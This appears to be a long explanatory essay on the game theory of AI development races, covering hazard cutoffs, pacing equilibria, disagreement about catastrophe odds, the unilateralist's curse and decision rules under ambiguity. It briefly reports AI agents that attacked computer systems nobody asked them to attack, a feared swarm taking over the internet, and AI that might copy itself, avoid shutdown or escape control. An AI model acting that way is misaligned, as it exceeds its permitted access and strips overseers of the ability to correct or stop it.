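A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a rate β. The simplest case has a constant hazard h whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose both firms start at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. For each unit of current profit, the two joint paths are worth:

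| What both firms do | Growth of profits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pace forever | g(α − β) | 1/(r − g(α − β)) |
| Race forever | α − β | 1/(r − (α − β) + h) |

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h, the annual chance of losing everything, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). The discount rate does not affect this cutoff. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the cutoff is 5% a year, because racing adds five percentage points of growth and a 5% annual chance of losing everything offsets that gain. A 5% annual hazard adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, so firms that care only about their own profits will race even when the risk is nearly that high.

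Below the cutoff, racing is the only equilibrium. A firm that races while its rival paces faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, so neither firm would keep to the slower pace.

Above the second cutoff, (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this cutoff is 15% a year. Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and always racing are equilibria.

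The second cutoff shows how danger can undermine Tan's first premise. If a firm is level with a rival that never slows down, it cannot reduce the hazard, because the rival's capability sets the hazard. The danger therefore doesn't affect the firm's choice, as in Tan's model. A firm that is slightly ahead sets the hazard itself. Above 15%, it would rather slow down and let its rival catch up than keep its lead and the added danger. A plan to race in every situation is then no longer credible, because either firm would abandon it once ahead.

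When the hazard grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2.5 percentage points for each year of racing. With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.1, the effective hazard is 9.6% for firms that discount the future at 20% a year, but only 5.1% for firms that discount it at 50%. Impatient firms are harder to deter because most of the danger comes later. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because pacing then sacrifices less growth. With a constant hazard, faster research can eliminate the racing equilibrium, because the second cutoff falls towards zero as g approaches 1. With a steadily rising hazard that starts at zero, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

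These results are about how likely a disaster is, whereas Tan's are about how bad it would be. Fudenberg and Koh fix the size of the loss at the firm's own future profits, but they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter racing in their model. In the constant-hazard case, if a disaster also cost each firm nine times what it could earn by pacing forever, and this extra loss grew with its profits, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

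### Secrecy and trust

A firm can weaken the deterrent by hiding its progress. If it races for a year before releasing the result, and g is 0.5, it gains a lead of half a year's full-speed progress before its rival can respond. Secrecy matters only between the two cutoffs. Below the lower one, firms cannot sustain pacing however open they are, and above the upper one, they can sustain it however long they keep their models secret. Joint racing also remains possible at any hazard in this version, because Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium that does not require the firms' threats to be credible.

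*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, uses another structure. It assumes that a firm can stop only once and never restart, and that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the extra profit from continuing no longer justifies the hazard. A higher hazard moves that point earlier. In one example, with rates read as annual, development lasts between 1.9 and 3.5 years, and doubling the hazard shortens this to between 0.9 and 1.7 years.

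Slow detection can reverse this result. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh also turn Tan's first premise into a matter of degree by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. They examine a case in which both firms would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, the firms always race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, either immediate stopping or endless racing can be an equilibrium. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, detecting more quickly whether a rival has stopped can hurt, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is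 fast enough, immediate stopping becomes stable again.

### Amodei's call to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These are the preferences of players in a coordination game. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for AI companies to slow down.

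Amodei gave two reasons for this change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He also thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

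The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody, so it was a warning shot in Tan's sense. It changed at least one leading competitor's public position, but that is weak evidence against Tan's prediction, which is about what companies do rather than what they advocate. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second step, common limits on the pace of progress, requires cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. A company in a coordination game would behave this way, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted to look responsible.

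The evaluators would shorten the time in which a company can race in secret, as Fudenberg and Koh's analysis calls for. Amodei also says that companies would not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead. An agreement that preserved the lead would need a way to hold back the other firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

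In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also objected to treating AI development as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build their systems and how societies govern them. This objection applies to the structure of the running example, in which q is the same however the players behave. It also makes the saviour premium more relevant, since companies that can make their systems safer may come to believe theirs are the safest.

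### Both answers in the running example

The build-or-pause game can produce Tan's result or its opposite, depending on what the rival does. If the rival builds, a player faces the expected loss qD whether or not it builds too, so building is better however large D is. If the rival pauses, the player risks a catastrophe only by building, so the full expected loss counts against building.

In the other models too, a larger loss from a catastrophe deters a player from racing if the player's own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, and encourages racing if restraint makes one more likely.

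| Situation | Effect of restraint on the chance of catastrophe | Effect of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, rival builds | None | None |
| Running example, rival pauses | Falls from q to 0 | Deters |
| Tan, rival equally careful | None | None |
| Tan, rival less careful | Rises | Speeds up the race |
| Roussel and colleagues, equally capable rival races | Falls from 15% to 12.3% | Deters |
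| Fudenberg and Koh, level with a rival that never slows | None | None |
| Fudenberg and Koh, rival slows in return | Falls to 0 | Deters |

A player who doesn't know which situation applies should not act as if the loss cancelled. In the running example, pausing is better if the rival's probability of pausing exceeds (1 − q)W/(qD). With q at 0.2 and W at 1, the threshold is 44% when D is 9 and only 4% when D is 99. Tan's conclusion therefore requires near certainty that the rival will build, and the player has to be more certain as the loss grows.

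The saviour premium also affects this argument, because a player may suspect that pausing would hand victory to a more reckless rival. If pausing raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it adds 0.09 to the expected loss when D is 9 and 0.99 when D is 99. A very large D therefore makes the decision depend on small differences in probability that nobody can measure, and doesn't automatically favour restraint.

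### Refining the numbers and neglecting the structure

The health economist who surveyed 42 readers of AI risk forums argued in a companion essay that people who study AI risk have put far too much effort into estimating parameters and too little into model structure. Better estimates cannot fix a model with the wrong structure. The field has expert surveys, prediction markets and several other ways of estimating parameters, but in a review of the main forums the economist found only one published structural model, Carlsmith's chain of six steps.

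The economist changed one assumption to show how much structure matters. Carlsmith's chain gives the chance that every step towards catastrophe happens, but not when. The economist replaced it with a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. Whichever comes first prevents the others. The economist kept the probability of each step fixed, drew the dates at random from the survey answers, and ran the race thousands of times.

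The chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median answers put the solution in 2060, a few years after the catastrophe. A model that uses only these medians leaves out the roughly one-fifth of respondents who expected the solution first. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

The experiment supports the general point better than it supports the new figure. Adding competing events to the model can only reduce the chance that the original one happens first, so the estimate was bound to fall. Some of the reduction also came from other disasters happening first, and that part doesn't mean the world is safer. The model assumes that safety comes from a single breakthrough, which the economist admits may not be true.

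A different structural change could raise the estimate. Another critic of Carlsmith suggested treating catastrophe as the default, with several things having to go right to prevent it. If survival requires six successes and each has a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. If catastrophe requires six failures and each has a 60% chance, it is 4.7%. Someone fairly optimistic about every step can therefore reach a much higher estimate than someone fairly pessimistic about every step, because they set up the problem differently.

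The economist suggests using models with dates to study whether a pause by American companies alone would raise or lower the risk. The answer depends on whether companies elsewhere would slow down, carry on or speed up. Competitors in the economist's model do not respond to one another, so its structure would have to change again.

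## When the players disagree about the danger

Most race models give every player the same estimate of the danger, although people who have studied AI risk put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from near zero to well above 10%. Roussel and colleagues suspect that differing beliefs, and what each country knows about the other's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational, but leave this to future work. The running example is simple enough to show some of these effects.

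### One optimist is enough for a race

Suppose W = 1 and D = 9, so the threshold q\* is 10%. An optimistic player puts q at 2% and a cautious one puts it at 20%. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own, so they expect different payoffs from the same choices.

| What a player does | Payoff the optimist expects | Payoff the cautious player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and the other pauses | 0 | 0 |
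| Builds, and the other pauses | 0.80 | −1 |
| Pauses, and the other builds | −1.16 | −2.6 |
| Builds, and the other builds | −0.18 | −1.8 |

The optimist does better by building, whether the cautious player builds or pauses. The cautious player would pause if the optimist did, but if the optimist builds, it expects a payoff of −1.8 from building and −2.6 from pausing, so it builds too. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race, which the cautious player joins despite expecting a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

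The optimist would also prefer a mutual pause, because it expects 0 from a pause and −0.18 from the race. Both players would therefore sign an enforceable ban, even though their estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold. That changes if losing is less bad than winning is good. In the earlier deadlock example, the loser loses only 0.2, so the optimist expects to gain 0.21 from the race and would refuse to sign.

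Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what an outsider could do about such a disagreement. In their model, each player buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. The players disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power produces. A government or a cloud company can offer one of them a discount.

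If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the players' views are far enough apart, the discount does more good when it goes to the player who thinks safety is expensive. If their views are closer, it can be safer to help the more complacent player. Jensen and colleagues explain a similar result for players who disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Helping the worried player pushes its rival to skimp on safety, and the worried player may not be able to make up for that. A complacent player with a comfortable lead has less reason to hurry.

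These results are patterns found by solving the model numerically for selected parameter values, and they have not been proved in general. The model also assumes that each player knows exactly what the other believes.

### Guessing what a rival thinks

In a three-part paper published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players don't know each other's payoffs or beliefs. Each player has one of several *types*, and a type includes everything about the player that others can't see. Chance assigns the types at the start. Each player learns only its own type and assigns probabilities to the others' types. A strategy specifies what each type would do, and the modeller can look for an equilibrium as usual.

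Suppose the cautious player doesn't know whether its rival is an optimist, who will certainly build, or another cautious player, who will pause. At q = 0.2, a player should pause only if it thinks its rival has more than a 4/9 chance of pausing, the 44% found earlier. Pausing is therefore better when p, the chance that the rival is an optimist, is below 5/9, or about 56%.

A player who thinks the danger is greater can tolerate more doubt about its rival. In general, pausing is better when q is above 1/(10 − 9p).

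| Chance that the rival is an optimist | Pausing is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 75% | 31% |
| 90% | 53% |

Hunter Ash claims that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. This is therefore about right for someone who is 90% sure that the rival will build.

The 5/9 limit assumes that cautious rivals pause, but a cautious rival will pause only if it thinks the other player is likely enough to pause too. Imagine two cautious companies, each 90% sure that the other is cautious. Each also thinks there is a 60% chance that a cautious rival will mistake it for an optimist and therefore build. Each then puts the chance that the other will pause at 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Pausing requires a chance of at least 44%, so both build, even though both are cautious and each thinks the other probably is too.

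Either company could decide to pause if it came to believe that q is 24% rather than 20%, or that the chance of being mistaken for an optimist is 50% rather than 60%. So a company's beliefs about what its rival believes can matter as much as its estimate of the danger. The guessing also has no natural end, because the rival's choice depends on what it thinks the company believes about it. Common knowledge that both are cautious would end the guessing, but both companies building would still be an equilibrium.

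Players may also disagree about whose system is dangerous. If the cautious player thinks its rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe but its own has only a 12% chance, it should pause only if the chance of facing a builder is below 14%, rather than 56%. Tan suggests that these differences could be real, because countries may invest different amounts in safety research. But if two players each think their own system is safer, at least one is wrong, and both have less reason to pause.

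Harsanyi's method usually assumes that players know how common each type is. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) drops this assumption. Its model separates doubt about the distribution of types from doubt about the particular rivals a player faces, and players update their beliefs about the distribution from round to round. This updating is little help to a government that has to decide only once whether to build the most advanced AI.

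### What verification can change

A company can't show that it is cautious just by saying so. The optimist in the running example gets 0.80 if its rival pauses and −0.18 if its rival builds, so it has good reason to sound as worried as a cautious company would. When the heads of several AI companies supported slowing down in September 2026, their statements therefore gave rivals little evidence of what they believed. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the market, which gives those firms another possible motive for supporting a slowdown. Opening a company's computing records to inspectors would be better evidence, because it would expose a secret project.

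Verification can also work without revealing anyone's beliefs, by giving a rival time to respond to cheating. The optimist, who puts q at 0.02, would keep to a mutual pause if it expected to win less than about 59% of the safe outcomes by cheating. It would still think the danger is small, but cheating would gain it too little to justify the risk.

Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* includes a "crazy type", a rival that never stops, which is a type in Harsanyi's sense. In one of the paper's examples, if the rates are read as annual, a race would last a year on average before disaster. Stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing, so firms need very little trust in each other to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If detecting that a rival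 has stopped takes more than about 28 months on average, rational firms can still agree to stop immediately. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Below about 7 months, stopping immediately is possible again.

### Sharing evidence

Some disagreements arise because people have seen different evidence. Others would remain even if everyone had seen the same evidence, because people started from different *priors*, the probabilities they held before seeing any. Players who started from the same probabilities have a *common prior*, and any difference between them now comes from what each has learned.

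In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. Rational people who update by Bayes' rule must have identical estimates if they have identical priors and their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

If the optimist at 2% and the cautious player at 20% started with a common prior and then saw independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives their combined odds of catastrophe as the product of their separate odds divided by their prior odds. They don't need to exchange the evidence, because each can infer the strength of the other's evidence from how far the other's estimate has moved.

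If both players started at 1%, the optimist has doubled its estimate, so its evidence was also worrying. Combining the evidence brings both to 34%, which puts them in a coordination game. If both started at 10%, the optimist's evidence was very reassuring. Combining the evidence then brings both to 4.4%, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing evidence in this second case ends the disagreement by making the cautious player optimistic too.

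For AI, none of the theorem's conditions clearly holds. Bostrom and colleagues think the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful, and there have been no AI catastrophes that could make different priors converge. Companies have reasons to misstate their estimates, and they keep much of their evidence secret from competitors. People may also be too attached to their views, or too busy, to update as Bayes' rule requires.

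### Why the disagreement lasts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed its 2022 tournament with a more intensive *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

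For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
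| More than 60% of humans dying within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforming humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not what changed their estimates. Yet each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between their estimates. The groups agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

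The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement could therefore remain well after governments have had to decide what to do.

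The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' most important questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics asked about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Research that answered one group's questions would often not have changed the other group's views. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that opinion within a group could shift quickly once a few respected members changed theirs.

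The sceptics approached these questions from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what has often happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans arrived. These starting points are much like different priors, and they lead people to interpret the same evidence differently. In the running example, where the threshold is 10%, the median sceptic would build, and the median concerned participant would be the cautious player, with an estimate of 20%.

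The study is limited because its organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, and because 22 participants are too few to represent either side. One reader suggested that the concerned side needs longer arguments because it is predicting a break with the past. Another agreed that this was probably why, but replied that a long argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to move forecasters with good records. The sceptics' records are a reason to take their doubts seriously, but they earned those records on questions with much shorter horizons.

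Such stubbornness also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers collaborations between scholars who disagreed. About 34% of participants reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. That outcome is harder to reach when the question is about a single future event.

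Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the disagreement. Field surveyed 111 researchers, graduate students and engineers, about a tenth of those contacted. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that users can control and switch off, while people in the other saw future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control.

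In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the term. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

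Field concludes that explanations of AI safety should start with the basic concepts. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern may produce familiarity rather than the reverse. Most of the survey's safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of the sample, also came from a single fellowship. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on whether familiarity produces concern, because its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and still put the risk at 0.12%.

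*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorts the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. In the running example, disputes about facts and causes affect q, while moral disputes, such as whether to count people who might have been born, affect D. Experiments could narrow the factual and causal disputes but would do little to narrow the moral ones.

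### The unilateralist's curse

Lasting disagreement is more dangerous when many people can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and who independently judge whether some action would be good. If the action is harmful, only one of them has to misjudge it for the harm to happen, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the *unilateralist's curse*.

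If each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act safe, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With five actors who are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty, it is 88%. The calculation assumes their mistakes are unrelated. If all five relied on the same study and always made the same mistake, the chance would be 10%, the same as for one actor.

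The unilateralist's curse is named after the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimates the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same problem arises when any one party can block something good. If a beneficial treaty needs five signatures and each government has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that it fails is also 41%. AI development has both problems, since one company can start a race but a pause may need everyone's agreement. In the running example, one player's optimism also gives even a cautious rival a reason to build.

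Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways of doing so. One is to share their information and reasoning, but this may be slow, the information itself is sometimes dangerous, and people may still disagree afterwards.

Alternatively, each person can correct their own estimate by asking what they would believe if they turned out to be the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, a typical error is one unit, and the action's true value is as likely to be positive as negative. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1. People can make this correction without communicating, but they must know roughly how many others could act and how large their errors tend to be.

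The third remedy is for each actor to accept the group's decision, even if they still think it is wrong. A majority vote among the five actors would approve the harmful act less than 1% of the time, whereas at least one would go ahead 41% of the time if each decided alone. People can also follow existing laws and customs, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result. In 1974 American biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

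One objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history may not support their principle. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to offset a different mistake. Neither reply shows that the principle would have done more good than harm, but the objection is weaker for actions that nobody could undo.

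Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often manage the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. Markets need entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people expect to fail. The curse therefore matters most where such protections are missing. Armstrong says this is true of rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

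The remedies assume that people are trying to do what is best for everyone, but AI companies and governments also want to win. Self-interest still gives a builder reason to correct an estimate that is too low, since a catastrophe would harm it too. An optimistic builder that puts q at 2% and learns that four well-informed rivals put it much higher should raise its estimate. But if the new estimate is still below 10%, it does better to build, and deferring to a vote would mean giving up an advantage it believes is real.

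Another question is who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote among the companies able to build the most advanced AI would leave out everyone who chose not to start such a company because they thought the danger too great.

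## Choosing without a single probability

A government whose advisers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 2% to 30% could average their estimates and use the result as q. It could instead keep the whole range and follow a decision rule designed for several probabilities. Economists and statisticians have proposed such rules since about 1950, and a puzzle about an urn shows why they thought a single probability might not be enough.

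### Ellsberg's urn

The puzzle comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. The person then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

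| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose red from the first pair and black or yellow from the second, which in each case was the bet with definite odds. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely. But yellow wins under both bets in the second pair, so preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that black is more likely than red.

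Ellsberg called such situations *ambiguous*. The statistician Leonard Savage had published axioms of rational choice, and anyone who follows them acts as if they had definite probabilities. Savage himself violated the axioms when Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg mainly asked colleagues at seminars and let them reconsider their answers, so his results show that the pattern persists after reflection but not how common it is. A minority preferred the ambiguous bets, which Ellsberg thought was just as reasonable.

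### Rules for acting on a range

Suppose W = 1, D = 9, q is somewhere between 0.02 and 0.30, and the rival pauses. Building then has an expected payoff of 1 − 10q, which falls from 0.8 at q = 0.02 to −2 at q = 0.30. Pausing has a payoff of 0.

Gilboa and Schmeidler set out the most cautious rule, *maxmin expected utility*, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). A player works out the expected utility of each choice under every probability it considers possible, and picks the choice whose lowest expected utility is highest. Building could be worth as little as −2, so the player pauses. The rule also fits the common answers to Ellsberg's puzzle, because a bet on red has a better worst case than a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" has a better worst case than a bet on "red or yellow".

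The statistician Abraham Wald proposed an older version that compares worst outcomes instead of worst expected utilities. If q is above zero, the worst outcome of building is a catastrophe, so a player using Wald's version would pause however small q was. Under the 1989 version, the player would build if every probability in its range was below 10%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about preferences. The central one, *uncertainty aversion*, is that someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the urn example, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on yellow has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the proportions are, whereas a bet on either colour alone might have no chance. Another assumption is that mixing both options with the same sure outcome never reverses a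 preference. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these and some more ordinary assumptions behaves as if they were applying maxmin to some set of probabilities. That set is inferred from the person's choices, so the theorem can't be used to decide whether a government's range should end at 15% or 30%.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best case. With the range above, a player should pause if the worst case gets more than 29% of the weight. Ellsberg suggested combining the worst case with a best estimate, which gets more weight the more confident the player is in it. If the best estimate of q is 8%, building has an expected payoff of 0.2 under that estimate, but the player should build only if the estimate gets more than 91% of the weight.

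*Minimax regret*, which Savage introduced, picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice the player could have made. Building leads to a regret of 2 if q is 0.30, and pausing leads to a regret of 0.8 if q is 0.02, so the player pauses. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maxmin, although the two agree only in special cases. If the top of the range falls to 0.15, for example, the largest regret from building is only 0.5, compared with 0.8 from pausing, so a player minimising regret builds, while a maxmin player still pauses.

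| Rule | q from 2% to 30% | q from 2% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Pause | Pause |
| Hurwicz | Pause if the worst case has a weight above 0.29 | Pause if the worst case has a weight above 0.62 |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Build |

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents maxmin and minimax regret as ways to cope with incomplete knowledge about superintelligent AI. It describes maximum regret as the furthest a choice can fall short of the best one, and notes that some decision theorists find minimizing it appealing. Researchers already use minimax regret for climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) extends the rule to doubts about which version of a climate model is right. It finds the best policy under each of many versions, calculates how much worse every other policy would do, and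 picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

A Bayesian, who thinks people should state a single probability, could object that these rules are just a roundabout way of picking one. In this example, the maxmin player acts as if q were 30%, and the player minimising regret acts as if it were 16%, the middle of the range. But the probability implied by a maxmin player's behaviour can change from one choice to another. In the urn example, a maxmin player acts as if there were no black balls when betting on black, and as if there were 60 when betting on red or yellow.

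That flexibility has drawbacks. Suppose that q is between 2% and 15%, and that a player could, as a third option, invest in a firm selling AI safeguards, which would gain 0.4 if q is 15% and lose 1 if it is 2%. A maxmin player refuses to build because the danger might be high, and also refuses to invest because the danger might be low. A player using minimax regret rejects the investment too, since it could bring a regret of 1.8, but having the option makes the player pause instead of build. This is because the option raises the largest regret from building to 0.9, while the largest regret from pausing stays at 0.8.

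### Where the range comes from

Someone who doubts any single value of q will probably also doubt that it lies between 2% and 30%. Maxmin requires less information, because the player only has to know whether the range extends above 10%. The answer still depends on whose estimates count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more. A maxmin player would build if they used only the median but pause if they considered the whole group credible, because one credible estimate above 10% is enough to make them pause.

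One way to base a range on evidence is to measure separately how much of the evidence points each way. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the mathematics for this method, and *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends it to policymakers. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

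- The *belief* in a star is 1/6, because one side out of six definitely has one.
- The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't.
- A reasonable *probability* is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

The difference between belief and plausibility is ignorance. If the person turned over the other three sides, all three numbers would become equal.

An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against one, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. An estimate of 25% could therefore come from an expert who assigns 25% to evidence for, 75% to evidence against, and none to ignorance, or from one who assigns 0.1% to evidence for, 0.3% to evidence against, and 99.6% to ignorance. The first expert thinks a catastrophe is fairly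 implausible, while the second has almost no evidence for one but can't rule it out.

Lohn asks policymakers who request a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers could show whether two advisers disagree about the evidence for danger, the evidence for safety, or how much is unknown. The answers alone do not settle what to do. If an adviser reports 2% for, 70% against and 28% ignorance, belief is 2% and plausibility is 30%, the same range as before. The probability is 2.8%. A player who acts on that probability would build if its rival pauses, while a maxmin player would act on the 30% and pause.

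Combining several experts' answers requires further choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%, since neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest represents evidence against one, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such differences are an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Asking the two questions is still useful because it doesn't require anyone to combine the answers.

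### Worst cases on both sides

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments may regulate AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. It relies partly on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which supports precautions against uncertain but catastrophic dangers. Sunstein adds that governments should choose the precautions that cost least.

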